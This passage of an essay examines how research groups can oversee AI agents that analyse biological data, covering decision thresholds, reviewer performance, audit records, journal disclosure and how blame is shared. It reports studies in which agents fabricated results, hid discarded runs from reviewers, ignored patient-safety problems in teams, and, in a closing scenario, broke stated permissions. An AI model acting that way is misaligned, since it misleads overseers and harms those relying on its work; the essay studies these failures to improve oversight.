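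Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 0.2, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that it is 0.2, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. This answer is not very convincing, because a scientist can give an estimate and say how uncertain it is without treating it as settled. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by examining the form in which they have to communicate their results.

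The probability depends on earlier choices, which also carry inductive risk. Before the immunologists can calculate it, they must decide whether a half-activated cell counts as inflamed. If they count it, they are more likely to report a difference that isn't there, and if they don't, they are more likely to miss a real one.

A probability also does not show how much testing supports it. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) suggests that an AI system's prediction of a 75 per cent chance of terminal cancer could require more tests, or more reliable ones, than a prediction of the same chance of flu.

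Jeffrey's proposal remains good practice where researchers can follow it. If a paper reports its estimates and their uncertainty, readers who face different consequences from an error can apply their own thresholds. But the authors still have to choose a title, write an abstract and decide which result to put first, and few readers will recalculate anything.

### Letting an agent apply the threshold

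Suppose the immunologists set a threshold of 0.90 for their main claim and let an agent apply it. They would have made the value judgement, leaving the agent only to estimate a probability and compare it with the threshold. This division of work is reasonable if the agent's estimates are accurate and depend on the data, and if the agent withholds claims that fall short.

A carefully chosen threshold can still lead a group to the worse choice if the agent's confidence ratings are inaccurate. For example, a group might assign a loss of 9 to accepting a false claim and a loss of 1 to rejecting a true one. If only 60 per cent of the claims that the agent rates above 0.90 are true, accepting one has an expected loss of 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, while rejecting it has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

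*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) treats a model's belief in a biological claim as a forecast, so one can check whether claims rated at 70 per cent turn out to be true 70 per cent of the time. An important limitation is that half the hypotheses in every field were true by design. In a search through thousands of genes, a far smaller share would be true, and a model that is well calibrated at even odds could be much too confident.

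An early audit suggested that agents were worse at interpretation than at analysis. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of the Kosmos agent's reports. The scientists confirmed 79.4 per cent overall, including 85.5 per cent of the statements based on data analysis and 82.1 per cent of those based on the literature, but only 57.9 per cent of those that combined the two. The last figure is rough because the percentages imply that only 19 statements combined the two, 11 of them accurate.

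One Kosmos case study shows the problem. The agent analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and concluded that cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making more from scratch. Its main finding closely matched an unpublished human analysis. But the data showed only how much of each chemical was present at one point in time, and researchers would have needed measurements over time to rule out new production. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the conclusion was not definitive.

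*EpiBench* (Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on shorter analyses in epigenomics, the study of chemical marks and packaging that affect which genes a cell can use. The best of 16 combinations of model and software used GPT-5.5 and passed 45.0 per cent of its attempts at 106 tasks. Across all combinations, agents got 68.2 per cent of the individual parts of answers right but passed only 31.0 per cent of attempts, because a pass required every part to be correct.

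Some of those failures were errors of judgement made after a correct calculation. Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed a sample of GPT-5.5's work and found seven tasks in which it had computed the correct result but submitted a different one. In four of them, the correct answer appeared in its output before it substituted a more familiar default or a biological expectation.

Newer models calculate more reliably, but their conclusions still vary. In *NIBench*, Zhong, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a November test in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra used data from a large Alzheimer's study to judge whether each of 36 claims was supported, contradicted or undetermined. In all 18 runs, the models' code reproduced the numbers they reported and passed checks for common data-processing errors. Yet each model agreed with the experts' conclusions in only 73.1 per cent of its 108 judgements.

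The two models had the same score but made different mistakes. Claude was too certain in 18 judgements and too cautious in 11, while GPT was too certain in 7 and too cautious in 22.

- **People with abnormal amyloid and tau, two proteins linked to Alzheimer's, progress to dementia faster.** Six of 36 people with both abnormalities developed dementia, compared with two of about 340 with neither. The experts called the claim supported, as did Claude in all three runs. GPT called it undetermined each time because there were so few cases, although its own analysis excluded the possibility of no difference at the usual 95 per cent level.
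- **Tau builds up faster in people who decline faster.** The experts redrew the participants at random 2,000 times, and only 68 per cent of the repeats supported the claim, so they called it undetermined. GPT agreed. Claude called it supported in all three runs, even though in at least one of them its own uncertainty range included zero.

In effect, the models applied different thresholds. A laboratory that doesn't choose its own threshold will use its model's, which may change when the laboratory switches models. These results come from three published studies of one group of participants, and the experts' answers also involve judgement, so the exact scores may not carry over to other research.

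An agent may also reach a correct conclusion without relying on the data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell datasets. Agents running on three Claude models answered 95 per cent correctly with the data and 83 per cent without it. Zhang and Li then edited the datasets to remove or reverse the evidence for the right answer. When they counted a correct answer only if the agent also responded to both changes, the score fell to 41 per cent.

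In one run, Zhang and Li deleted the gene that was the correct answer. The agent noticed that the gene was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". When they reversed the evidence, the Claude agents followed the new data in 61 per cent of runs. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-known biology, but most of the agents that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. In ten of the tasks, replacing the gene names with meaningless codes raised the share of runs in which agents followed the reversed evidence from 58 to 93 per cent. The agents could analyse the data, but their prior knowledge of the genes seems to have interfered. This is a serious weakness in research, where the most valuable results often contradict what people expect.

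The remaining condition is that the agent withholds claims that the evidence cannot support. In FlowBench, every model declined the questions that the evidence could not answer, but agents do worse in other tests. After Zhang and Li removed the evidence, the Claude agents reported in only 35 per cent of runs that the data could not settle the question, and in 84 per cent of those runs they still gave the original answer. Adding "the provided data are insufficient" as an option more than halved the credit they earned for unsupported answers, without lowering their accuracy on the intact data.

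Better models alone may not fix this. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) cites AgentAbstain, a test made up of 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, an agent should act on one task and abstain from the other. The best of 17 models got 59.5 per cent of the pairs right, and the ability to abstain was largely independent of the ability to solve tasks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, concludes that agents can learn to abstain but that current ones systematically lack the skill. It also cites evidence that abstention often fails when a model is most uncertain.

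A person may therefore set a threshold and let an agent apply it when there are many claims and a mistake about any one of them would do little harm. If the immunologists had a properly designed study and 300 candidate genes, an agent could pick those with at least a 10 per cent chance of being worth a quick laboratory test. The group should first check the agent's probabilities on genes for which the answer is already known, hiding the names of some. An ordinary program should compare each probability with the threshold, so that the agent cannot make exceptions. If the group later wants to use the same list to design a diagnostic test, mistakes will have different consequences, and people need to set a new threshold.

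A person should set the threshold for the claims in a paper's title and abstract and decide whether each claim meets it. There are usually only a few of these claims, and other researchers and companies may act on them. The agent can draft each claim at the strength the evidence seems to support, list the gates it has passed and failed, and add the next weaker version. An immunologist choosing between "patients have more of these cells" and "these cells help to cause the disease" can then see what evidence the stronger claim would need.

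## Whether human review catches errors

Requiring a person to approve a paper's main claims protects readers only if that person notices when a claim is wrong. Many organisations assume that people will. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the output. Yet in recent experiments, people who checked an AI system's work often missed errors.

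### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A reviewer may follow bad advice, or may overlook a problem because the machine did not mention it. For example, an immunologist might suspect that a cluster consists of dying cells but still accept the agent's label of "activated". Another might never ask how the laboratory divided the samples between batches because the agent's summary leaves this out.

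*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often people follow bad advice. Participants made an identification, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong answer was 9.0 per cent among the general public and 3.9 per cent among cadets at the US Military Academy. The experiment did not cover problems that the AI system fails to mention, which may matter more in research.

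Specialists may also be less prone to automation bias than the best-known experiments suggest. Many of those experiments used paid online workers who had no stake in the task, according to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025). When specialists did a task from their own work, researchers found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none.

People check less as a tool proves reliable. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Checking less is partly reasonable, and the interviewees said they looked harder at important work. However, seeing an agent handle twenty well-designed studies correctly gives users little evidence about how it will handle a badly designed one.

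### How many errors people find

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to scientific peer review. Their AI research agent had built a model that predicts how mutations affect proteins, and an AI system wrote a paper about the work. The researchers then altered the paper in 36 places so that it misrepresented the code or the agent's logs. They left out alterations that were very easy to spot or almost impossible to find in the time available.

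Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to find errors. Four received the paper and the code, and were not allowed to use AI tools. They reported 21 problems in total, only one of which matched an alteration. The other four also received the full records of the agent's work and an *audit agent*, an AI system that answers questions about those records. They reported 33 problems in total, 14 of which matched an alteration.

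The second group did far better, but its members still missed about 90 per cent of the alterations. Automation bias can't explain much of the first group's result, since its members knew their job was to find errors. They had too much code to read in an hour and no quick way to compare it with the paper.

The experiment was small, and some of the unmatched findings may have been real problems. The second group also had two advantages, the records and the AI help, so we can't tell how much each contributed. More importantly, every alteration created a mismatch between the paper and the work behind it. The immunologists' main error is different, because an accurate report of their analysis would still contain it.

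Dissanayake and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects. Many were still highly confident, although some had run only general checks and others had misread evidence of the defect.

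The main errors in the ten-person study, letting disease coincide with batch and counting cells instead of people, also trigger no warning from the software.

None of these experiments measured how many errors bioinformaticians find in an agent's analysis of molecular data. The closest biomedical evidence is *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), in which reviewers examined the work of several AI systems, including Biomni. They raised 51 concerns about three existing systems and 3 concerns about the developers' own system. One reviewer noticed that a system had run 159 statistical tests without correcting for multiple testing. Reviewers can evidently find serious errors, but the developers did not count the errors that reviewers missed.

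Queen and colleagues also describe a biological error by their agent, which was studying immune cells under the direction of a computational biologist. The agent needed to identify paralogs, which are genes descended from copies of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes whose names began with the same letters, so it counted every gene starting with "CD" as one family, though many of them are unrelated. The mistake undermined the conclusion of that round of research, and the team discovered it only in a later audit.

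Most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, so we know little about how people check agents in their everyday work. A laboratory should therefore not assume a success rate for its reviewers. Even experts disagree about which analyses are sound, as they did when judging the opposing analyses collected by Miao and colleagues.

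### Three ways to put a person in the loop

A review's success also depends on what the reviewer can change. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify human-in-the-loop arrangements using an idea from the theory of computation, a program that can pause and consult an outside source called an *oracle*. Here the oracle is a person, and a question to that person is a *real query* if the answer can change the result in some way other than stopping the program.

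| Arrangement | Real queries | Example in the ten-person study | Likely failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The immunologist accepts the draft or stops the project | Automation bias, fatigue, or too little courage or authority to stop |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the final output | The immunologist picks one of three versions of the main claim | Incomplete information, too little time, no second check |
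| Involved interaction | More than one | The immunologist decides on exclusions, then clustering, then the claim | Fatigue, unclear roles, many small exchanges that change little |

Under this classification, an approval gate is trivial monitoring if the reviewer can only approve or halt, and a real query if a refusal makes the agent take a different path. Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible, because each question also gives the person some insight into what the machine is doing. Their argument is theoretical, and the number of questions is a poor guide to safety. In the original ten-person study, the power to halt the analysis would have been enough, provided the reviewer saw how the samples were divided.

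Chiodo and colleagues also sort failures into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface between machine and person, the person, and outside circumstances. They apply these to a crash in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. An employee sat at the wheel to intervene if necessary, but had had nothing to do for 19 minutes and was looking down. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but misclassified them for the next 4.1 seconds. It warned the employee only 0.2 seconds before impact. Even an attentive person could have done little with that warning, because 0.2 seconds is about a human reaction time.

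All five kinds of failure could happen in the immunology group. The agent might count cells as people, the workflow might bring the draft to the reviewer the night before a deadline, and the summary might leave out the batches. The reviewer might be tired, or a funder might be pressing for a positive result. Telling reviewers to concentrate would address only one of these problems.

### Which choices to review

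Suppose an agent makes 200 choices in an analysis, 10 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors they see. If *s* is the share of the errors among the choices under review, the expected number left afterwards is

10 × (1 − 0.6*s*).

| Review | Errors seen | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 choices | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 40 choices at random | 2 | 1.2 | 8.8 |
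| 40 well-chosen choices | 8 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

Reviewing the well-chosen 40 takes a fifth of the work and leaves only about one more error than reviewing all 200. It may leave fewer if reading all 200 tires the reviewer so much that their success rate falls below 48 per cent, because more than 5.2 errors would then remain after the full review.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. Suppose the reviewer replaces 3 per cent of the sound choices they read with wrong ones. Reading all 200 would add 5.7 errors to the 4 that remain. The total would be 9.7, which is hardly better than no review. Reading the well-chosen 40, which include 32 sound choices, would add about one error, for a total of 6.2.

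The advantage depends on knowing which choices to check. The immunologists could start with those that need approval at a gate, such as exclusions, and add any retry that altered a threshold. Errors in these choices also do the most damage, which the table doesn't show because it counts all errors equally. If the group also checks a few of the remaining choices at random in every project, it will gradually learn whether its selection misses errors.

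Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To make the results 76 per cent reliable, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work but only 29.6 per cent of the other's. A laboratory choosing an agent should therefore consider how much review the agent needs as well as how accurate it is.

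### Whether AI reviewers help

An AI reviewer can read all 200 choices without getting tired. Software developers have the most experience with AI review. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each containing a human-confirmed bug. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug within its first five comments in 71.9 per cent of cases. A model from five months earlier did so in 47.7 per cent.

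Half of the bugs were discovered only after developers accepted the change, so the original human review had missed them. The best AI reviewer found 64.2 per cent of these, which suggests that it can catch some errors that people miss. It did worse on bugs that a reviewer could not find by reading the changed code alone. Confounding between disease and batch is such a problem, because the code may be correct and the evidence may be in a laboratory notebook.

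AI reviewers may still miss the same errors as AI analysts. Ang and colleagues point out that the agents that plan, run and evaluate an analysis may all use the same family of models or the same sources, and so may agree on the same wrong marker gene. If a human reviewer left four errors and an AI reviewer then caught 60 per cent of them, 1.6 would remain, but all four would remain if the AI reviewer missed the same errors as the person. Using a model from a different company may reduce this overlap but does not guarantee independence.

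Adding more agents can also leave each one doing less to prevent harm. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Either one agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight programmers.

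The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than a single agent's. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but no more than about 5 with two weaker models. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

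Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often. When they noticed a danger to patients, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. These differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84 per cent of the gap in the sepsis task, but less of the gap in a second task about recommending news articles.

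The most reliable remedy was to give one agent responsibility for the whole program's safety and permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. All the agents used Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

A team of agents could fail in the same way on the immunologists' data. One might filter the cells, another cluster them and a third compare the groups, each doing its part well, without any of them checking whether the samples could answer the question. One agent should check the design of the whole study and have the authority to stop the comparison. One person should have the same job, because five co-authors can each assume that another has checked the batches.

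It is less clear whether AI reviews help people find serious errors. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems, but did not find additional serious ones or save time. But in the experiment by Queen and colleagues, people with an audit agent found many more errors. This is possibly because a finished review directs attention to the problems it lists, while an audit agent lets people investigate their own suspicions. If so, the immunologists should write down their own concerns before they read an AI review.

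### Losing the skill to check

Researchers may become worse at checking analyses as they stop doing them. Lotz and Wenzel argue that someone who has never designed an analysis cannot judge whether an agent is doing it properly. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's older work on the "ironies of automation", in which she pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and deprives them of the experience they need to intervene. One of their interviewees said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI."

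This argument rests on anecdotes, and none of these studies measured how fast scientists lose the ability to check. Losing some skills also does no harm. Biologists don't need to be able to align millions of reads by hand, for example. But a reviewer needs to understand why patients and controls should share a batch and why a thousand cells from one person are not a thousand independent observations. Someone can learn both without being a good programmer.

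If the reviewer in the earlier example caught only 30 per cent of the errors they saw, reading the well-chosen 40 would leave 7.6 errors instead of 5.2. A laboratory can try to prevent such a decline by having students analyse a small dataset themselves before they supervise an agent. It can also plant known errors in practice drafts and count how many its members find. This would train them and let the laboratory estimate its own success rate, which no published study can supply.

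### What a reviewer needs to see

A skilled reviewer still needs the right information, and a finished paper often lacks it. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from their agent's report on classifying stars, altered 25 of them and asked an AI auditor to find the altered ones. They scored the auditor on a scale where 1 means flagging every altered claim and no others. It scored 0.965 when it had the records of the work, but 0.268 when it had only the report.

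In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some AI analysts invented their results, and others repeated published findings from their training instead of analysing the data. A report of such a run could look normal, so sometimes only the full record of the run can show whether an analysis took place.

However, a complete record helps only if auditors can find the relevant evidence in it. Queen and colleagues also tested auditors on the records of an ordinary coding agent. The agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it, and its report left out a warning about this. All three auditors assigned to find this omission missed it, although the evidence was in the files, scattered across separate experiments.

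Trattner proposes keeping a short record during the work so that others can check the choices that AI influenced. Ang and colleagues set out what such a *decision record* could contain: the decision, the alternatives, the evidence or rule, the uncertainty, the action, the approver and the outputs affected. A record for the ten-person study might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which of the twelve clusterings to use for the paper's main claim |
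| Alternatives | All twelve settings; the patients' cluster appears separately only at the ninth and tenth |
| Evidence | The clusters found at each setting; the sample list, with all patients in batch 1 and all controls in batch 2 |
| Uncertainty | No setting can separate the effect of the disease from that of the batch |
| Action | The agent proposed the ninth setting; the group refused, kept all twelve results and will make no claim about the disease |
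| Approver | M. Keller, statistician, 9 March, before anyone drafted the abstract |
| Outputs affected | Cluster names, gene list, main figure, abstract |

A colleague could read this in a minute and open the sample list to check it. The record would have been useful even if Keller had made the wrong decision. A laboratory that later failed to find the cell state would know that the original group had seen it at only two settings, and could see who had accepted the risk.

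Agents should not write these records unaided. Because a model's explanations can be unreliable, an agent might give sensible reasons that had no influence on its choice. It might also not recognize a choice as a decision. It is safer for ordinary software to copy the settings, files and times from the log and to start a new record whenever a threshold or reference file changes. The person who approves the choice should write their own reason.

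Ang and colleagues would connect these records in a *claim-to-evidence graph*, which links each claim in a paper to its interpretation, the statistical result, the analytical decisions, the software run, the reference data, the samples and the original question. Standard workflow records show how the software produced a result, but not why the result supports a biological claim. With the graph, a reader could follow the links from "disease-specific immune-cell state" back to the sample list and discover the two batches.

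Each item in the graph also has a label for the strength of its evidence, such as "statistically supported", "contradicted" or "experimentally validated". These labels help only if they are correct. If the agent counted cells as people, it might mark its own result as statistically supported.

The graph is part of *THREAD-Bio*, the reporting framework that Ang and colleagues propose. Its ten domains are:

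1. the biological question and study design
2. data and reference provenance, meaning where these came from and in which version
3. the agent's specification
4. its instructions and decision rights
5. the tools it ran
6. validation of the analysis
7. validation of the biology
8. human oversight
9. materials for reproducing the work
10. ethics and governance

Software would summarise routine operations, and people would add a record when an agent excluded a sample, changed the main comparison or strengthened a claim about mechanism. Researchers would not have to save every command or publish the model's private reasoning.

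THREAD-Bio is an untested proposal. Ang and colleagues want several researchers to apply it to the same systems to measure how long it takes and how often users disagree. They also want to know whether its records reveal errors that don't show up in ordinary logs. They recommend simplifying the framework if the work outweighs the benefit.

### What journals should ask for

Most journals currently ask authors to disclose AI use, which requires much less detail than a record of their decisions. *Disclosure is not documentation* says a brief statement is enough for help with spelling or grammar, but calls for a structured account when AI affected the substance of the research. Such accounts are rare. UC OSPO Network's *Who Did the Thinking?* reports a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which of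 its suggestions the researchers had accepted, rejected or revised.

Resnik and colleagues give four reasons for disclosure: it assigns credit fairly, helps others reproduce the work, provides evidence for investigating problems, and supports public trust. Naming the model helps with credit but does little for reproduction or an investigation, which depend on knowing what the agent did. Research Information's *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* points out that authors may be unable to reconstruct how they used AI, so they can't always supply these details later.

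The best argument against heavy disclosure rules is that they encourage researchers to hide their AI use. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) makes this argument about vague and demanding requirements, and adds that they do little for reproducibility or trust. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey in which 17 per cent of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write part of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47 per cent said they were willing to. Disclosure is also a poor sign of openness in general. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency* found that researchers who included a disclosure statement in their preprints did not reliably share their code or data.

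This argument is persuasive for help with writing but weaker for scientific decisions. Readers don't need to know who corrected the grammar, but they need to know that the immunologists' cluster appeared at only two of twelve settings, whether a person or an agent did the clustering. Journals could therefore ask for a record of consequential decisions in every study, including those made by people. Authors would then have less reason to hide their use of AI, since disclosing it would not add paperwork.

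Critics on the other side think disclosure is too weak a requirement. Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough* argues that delegating a task to AI is a choice of method, so researchers should have to justify it as well as report it. A decision record partly meets this demand by giving the reasons for each important choice, but it does not explain why the group used an agent.

Authors also face inconsistent rules. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* (2025), based on interviews with journal editors, concludes that it is often unclear when authors must disclose AI use and in how much detail. To address this, a group linked to the World Conferences on Research Integrity is drafting a global standard and holding three rounds of consultation, supported by COPE, the International Science Council and other bodies, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared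 Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026).

A consultation paper from the International Science Council (2026) proposes that authors report what they used AI for and how it may have influenced the results. They would report more when AI replaced a researcher's decisions than when it gave minor help, and the reports would follow a common structure that allows for differences between fields. Under such a standard, the immunologists might need only a paragraph in their methods section and a supplementary file of perhaps a dozen decision records.

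## How responsibility is divided among people and institutions

The person who approves a decision is rarely the only one who could have prevented a harmful result. For example, an analyst who accepts an AI agent's clustering usually did not build the agent or choose what it displays. If the published result is wrong and harms someone, at least nine parties may share responsibility.

| Party | What it controls | What it may know that others do not |
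|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The request to the agent, the data it receives, the first check of its output | What the agent did in this project |
| Principal investigator (the head of the laboratory) | The study design, the staff, the decision to submit | How the laboratory collected and processed the samples |
| Co-authors | Their own contributions and their consent to publish | The weak points of their own part |
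| Institution | Which agents staff may use, and their training | Incidents in other laboratories |
| Maker of the agent | Its tools, permissions and logs, and what a reviewer sees | How it fails across many users |
| Model provider | The language model inside the agent, and when that model changes | Weaknesses that appeared in its own tests |
| Funder | The money and its conditions | Problems that recur across grants |
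| Journal | What authors must report, and whether to publish or retract | The referees' doubts |
| Regulator | Whether a trial or product may go ahead | Companies' unpublished data |

The maker of an agent often builds it on another company's model. The maker may then be unable to find out why the model misbehaves, and the model provider may not know that biologists are using it.

### Responsibility that follows control

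King describes a similar chain of actors and thinks it too simple to hold the scientist who presses the final button responsible for everything. King argues that a party's responsibility should instead depend on four things:

- its control over the action that caused the harm
- whether it knew of the risk or could reasonably have foreseen it
- its capacity to prevent or reduce the harm
- the duties formally assigned to it

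Under this principle, the laboratory is clearly responsible for the batch error in the ten-person study. It controlled the batches, and an experienced immunologist would have foreseen the problem. Moving a few tubes would have prevented it, and the head of the laboratory had a duty to get the design checked. The model provider meets none of the four conditions.

King does not explain how to weigh the conditions when different people meet different ones. Suppose a clinician co-author knew that all the patients' samples were in one batch but had no duty to check the design, while the statistician had that duty but did not know about the batches. The statistician seems more at fault, because asking about batches is a basic part of the job and would have taken one email. But if the clinician understood how the batching affected the result and kept quiet, the clinician would be at least as much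 to blame.

King wants institutions to settle such questions before an autonomous system starts work, using a *responsibility map* that names who does what. The left column below lists what King thinks the map should specify, and the right column shows how the immunologists might fill it in.

| What the map specifies | Possible entry for the ten-person study |
|---|---|
| Who may authorise each class of experiment | The head of the laboratory, once the review board has approved any new blood samples |
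| Who monitors the work | The bioinformatician who runs the agent |
| Who can suspend the system | Any member of the group, and the university's computing service |
| Who verifies the conclusions | The statistician, M. Keller |
| Who investigates failures | The university's research integrity officer, with an analyst from another group |
| Who reports incidents | The head of the laboratory, to the journal, the university and the agent's maker |
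| Who is legally and ethically accountable | The head of the laboratory for the paper, and the university for allowing the agent |

King adds that the allocation should be clearer when the system is more autonomous or its actions are harder to reverse. A map like this would have helped the immunologists, since it gives one person the job of checking the conclusions. But a university can assign duties only to its own staff. It can bind the agent's maker only through a contract, and it may have no contract with the model provider. A university could also protect itself by assigning every duty to junior staff. An assignment should therefore count only if the person has the authority, information, competence and time to do the job.

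### Two simpler rules

One alternative is to make the user answer for everything the agent does. Readers would always know whom to ask, and users would have a strong motive to check its work. Resnik and colleagues come close to this position but acknowledge that it may seem harsh, because we do not usually hold principal investigators fully responsible for the misdeeds of their students and staff. But unlike an agent, a student who fabricates data can answer for it.

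The rule is better for assigning accountability than blame, since a careful user may have had no way to detect a fault in the software. It also gives the agent's maker too little reason to repair faults. Suppose a fault would take the maker 200 hours to fix, while 1,000 laboratories each spend two hours checking for it. The laboratories would spend 2,000 hours in total, ten times as long as the maker would need to fix the fault. In this example, the maker is what legal scholars call the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost.

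The other alternative is to hold whoever profits liable. A company that keeps the gains from a risky activity should arguably bear the losses too, and it can buy insurance and pass the cost on through its prices. An injured patient would not have to work out which of nine parties made the mistake.

However, profit is a poor guide to fault. A company may earn millions from a drug after checking the evidence as carefully as possible, while the maker of a free research agent may earn nothing from it even if it has a dangerous defect. University laboratories usually gain more reputation than money, so this rule would give them little financial reason to check their work. The rule is therefore better for deciding who should compensate a patient than who did wrong. King's principle is the best of the three for assigning blame, although it takes more work to apply.

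### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on a person who had little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a *moral crumple zone*, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

Chiodo and colleagues see the 2018 Uber crash as a case of this kind. The employee at the wheel had almost no warning, yet criminal liability fell on the employee, not Uber. The employee was allegedly watching a phone and may have been partly to blame. But Uber had designed an arrangement that required constant attention from someone with nothing to do, and investigators criticised the company's safety culture.

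A researcher who approves an agent's work is in a moral crumple zone if other people decided what the researcher would see, how long the review could take or whether the researcher could refuse. A laboratory head who approves 60 requests in an afternoon without reading them is not in a crumple zone, because the head could have arranged fewer requests or more time. A doctoral student ordered by the head to approve the same 60 requests probably is.

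Adding an approver can also make decisions worse. King cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. These losses were particularly common in decision-making tasks. When the AI was better than the person, involving the person often reduced performance. An institution that adds a reviewer in such a case may have someone to blame for errors but make less accurate decisions. This is another reason for institutions to test their reviewers with planted errors.

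Chiodo and colleagues argue that closer human involvement also makes failures harder to trace. If a person only accepts or rejects the final output, it is easy to establish what that person did but hard to see how the machine reached its result. Exchanging many questions and answers with the machine makes the process easier to understand, but it is then harder to tell which exchange caused a failure. They consider this trade-off unavoidable.

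Tracing an error to a particular decision is probably easier in bioinformatics than in driving, because a laboratory can rerun an analysis and change one decision at a time. If restoring an excluded patient makes a false cluster disappear, the exclusion contributed to the error. The laboratory can run this test only if it has kept the data, code and software versions. Even then, two decisions may together cause an error that neither would cause alone.

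### A trial built on a false cell state

Suppose the immunologists publish the agent's draft, which says that a disease-specific immune-cell state helps drive the disease. A small company starts a trial of a drug that kills those cells, and two participants develop serious infections. Another laboratory then shows that the apparent cell state came from differences between batches.

The paper had two faults. All the patients' samples were in one batch. The cluster also appeared at only two of the twelve clustering settings, and the agent's report did not mention this. How much blame each party deserves depends on what happened before publication.

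| Party | Nobody looked at the analysis | A reviewer looked, but the agent did not show the discarded runs | The agent broke its stated permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst and principal investigator | Most of the blame for both faults | Blame for the batches, little for the hidden runs | Blame for the batches, and some for the runs if they relied on a written instruction alone |
| University | Some, if it had no rules for reviewing agents' work | Some, if it chose the agent without asking what reviewers would see | Some, if it gave the agent more access than the group requested |
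| Maker of the agent | Little, unless it told users that review was unnecessary | Most of the blame for the hidden runs | Most of the blame for the runs, if it promised to enforce the permissions |
| Model provider | Little | Little | Some, if it knew that the model tended to ignore limits and did not warn the maker |

In the first version, the researchers could have found both faults with an hour's work. The sample list was in the project folder, the discarded runs were in the log, and no one had set them an impossible deadline. They are not in a moral crumple zone, because they had control and could foresee that an agent might make mistakes, but chose not to check.

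In the second version, a statistician spent a day on the analysis and asked sensible questions, but the software displayed only the selected clustering. If the statistician asked how many settings the agent had tried and the software reported only one, the maker is responsible for the false answer. If the statistician never asked, they bear a small share of the blame, since anyone who reviews a clustering should know that there may have been others. The laboratory did not need the agent to find out how the batches were prepared, however, because it had prepared them itself. If the batches had been balanced and the hidden runs were the only fault, blaming the statistician for the whole error would make them a moral crumple zone.

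In the third version, the group had forbidden the agent to discard any result without approval, but the agent discarded one anyway. The group's responsibility depends largely on how the rule was set. If the maker sold a system that was supposed to block deletions and the block failed, the group could reasonably have relied on it. If the group only typed the rule into its request, it should have known that agents often depart from written instructions. A locked folder would have been a better safeguard.

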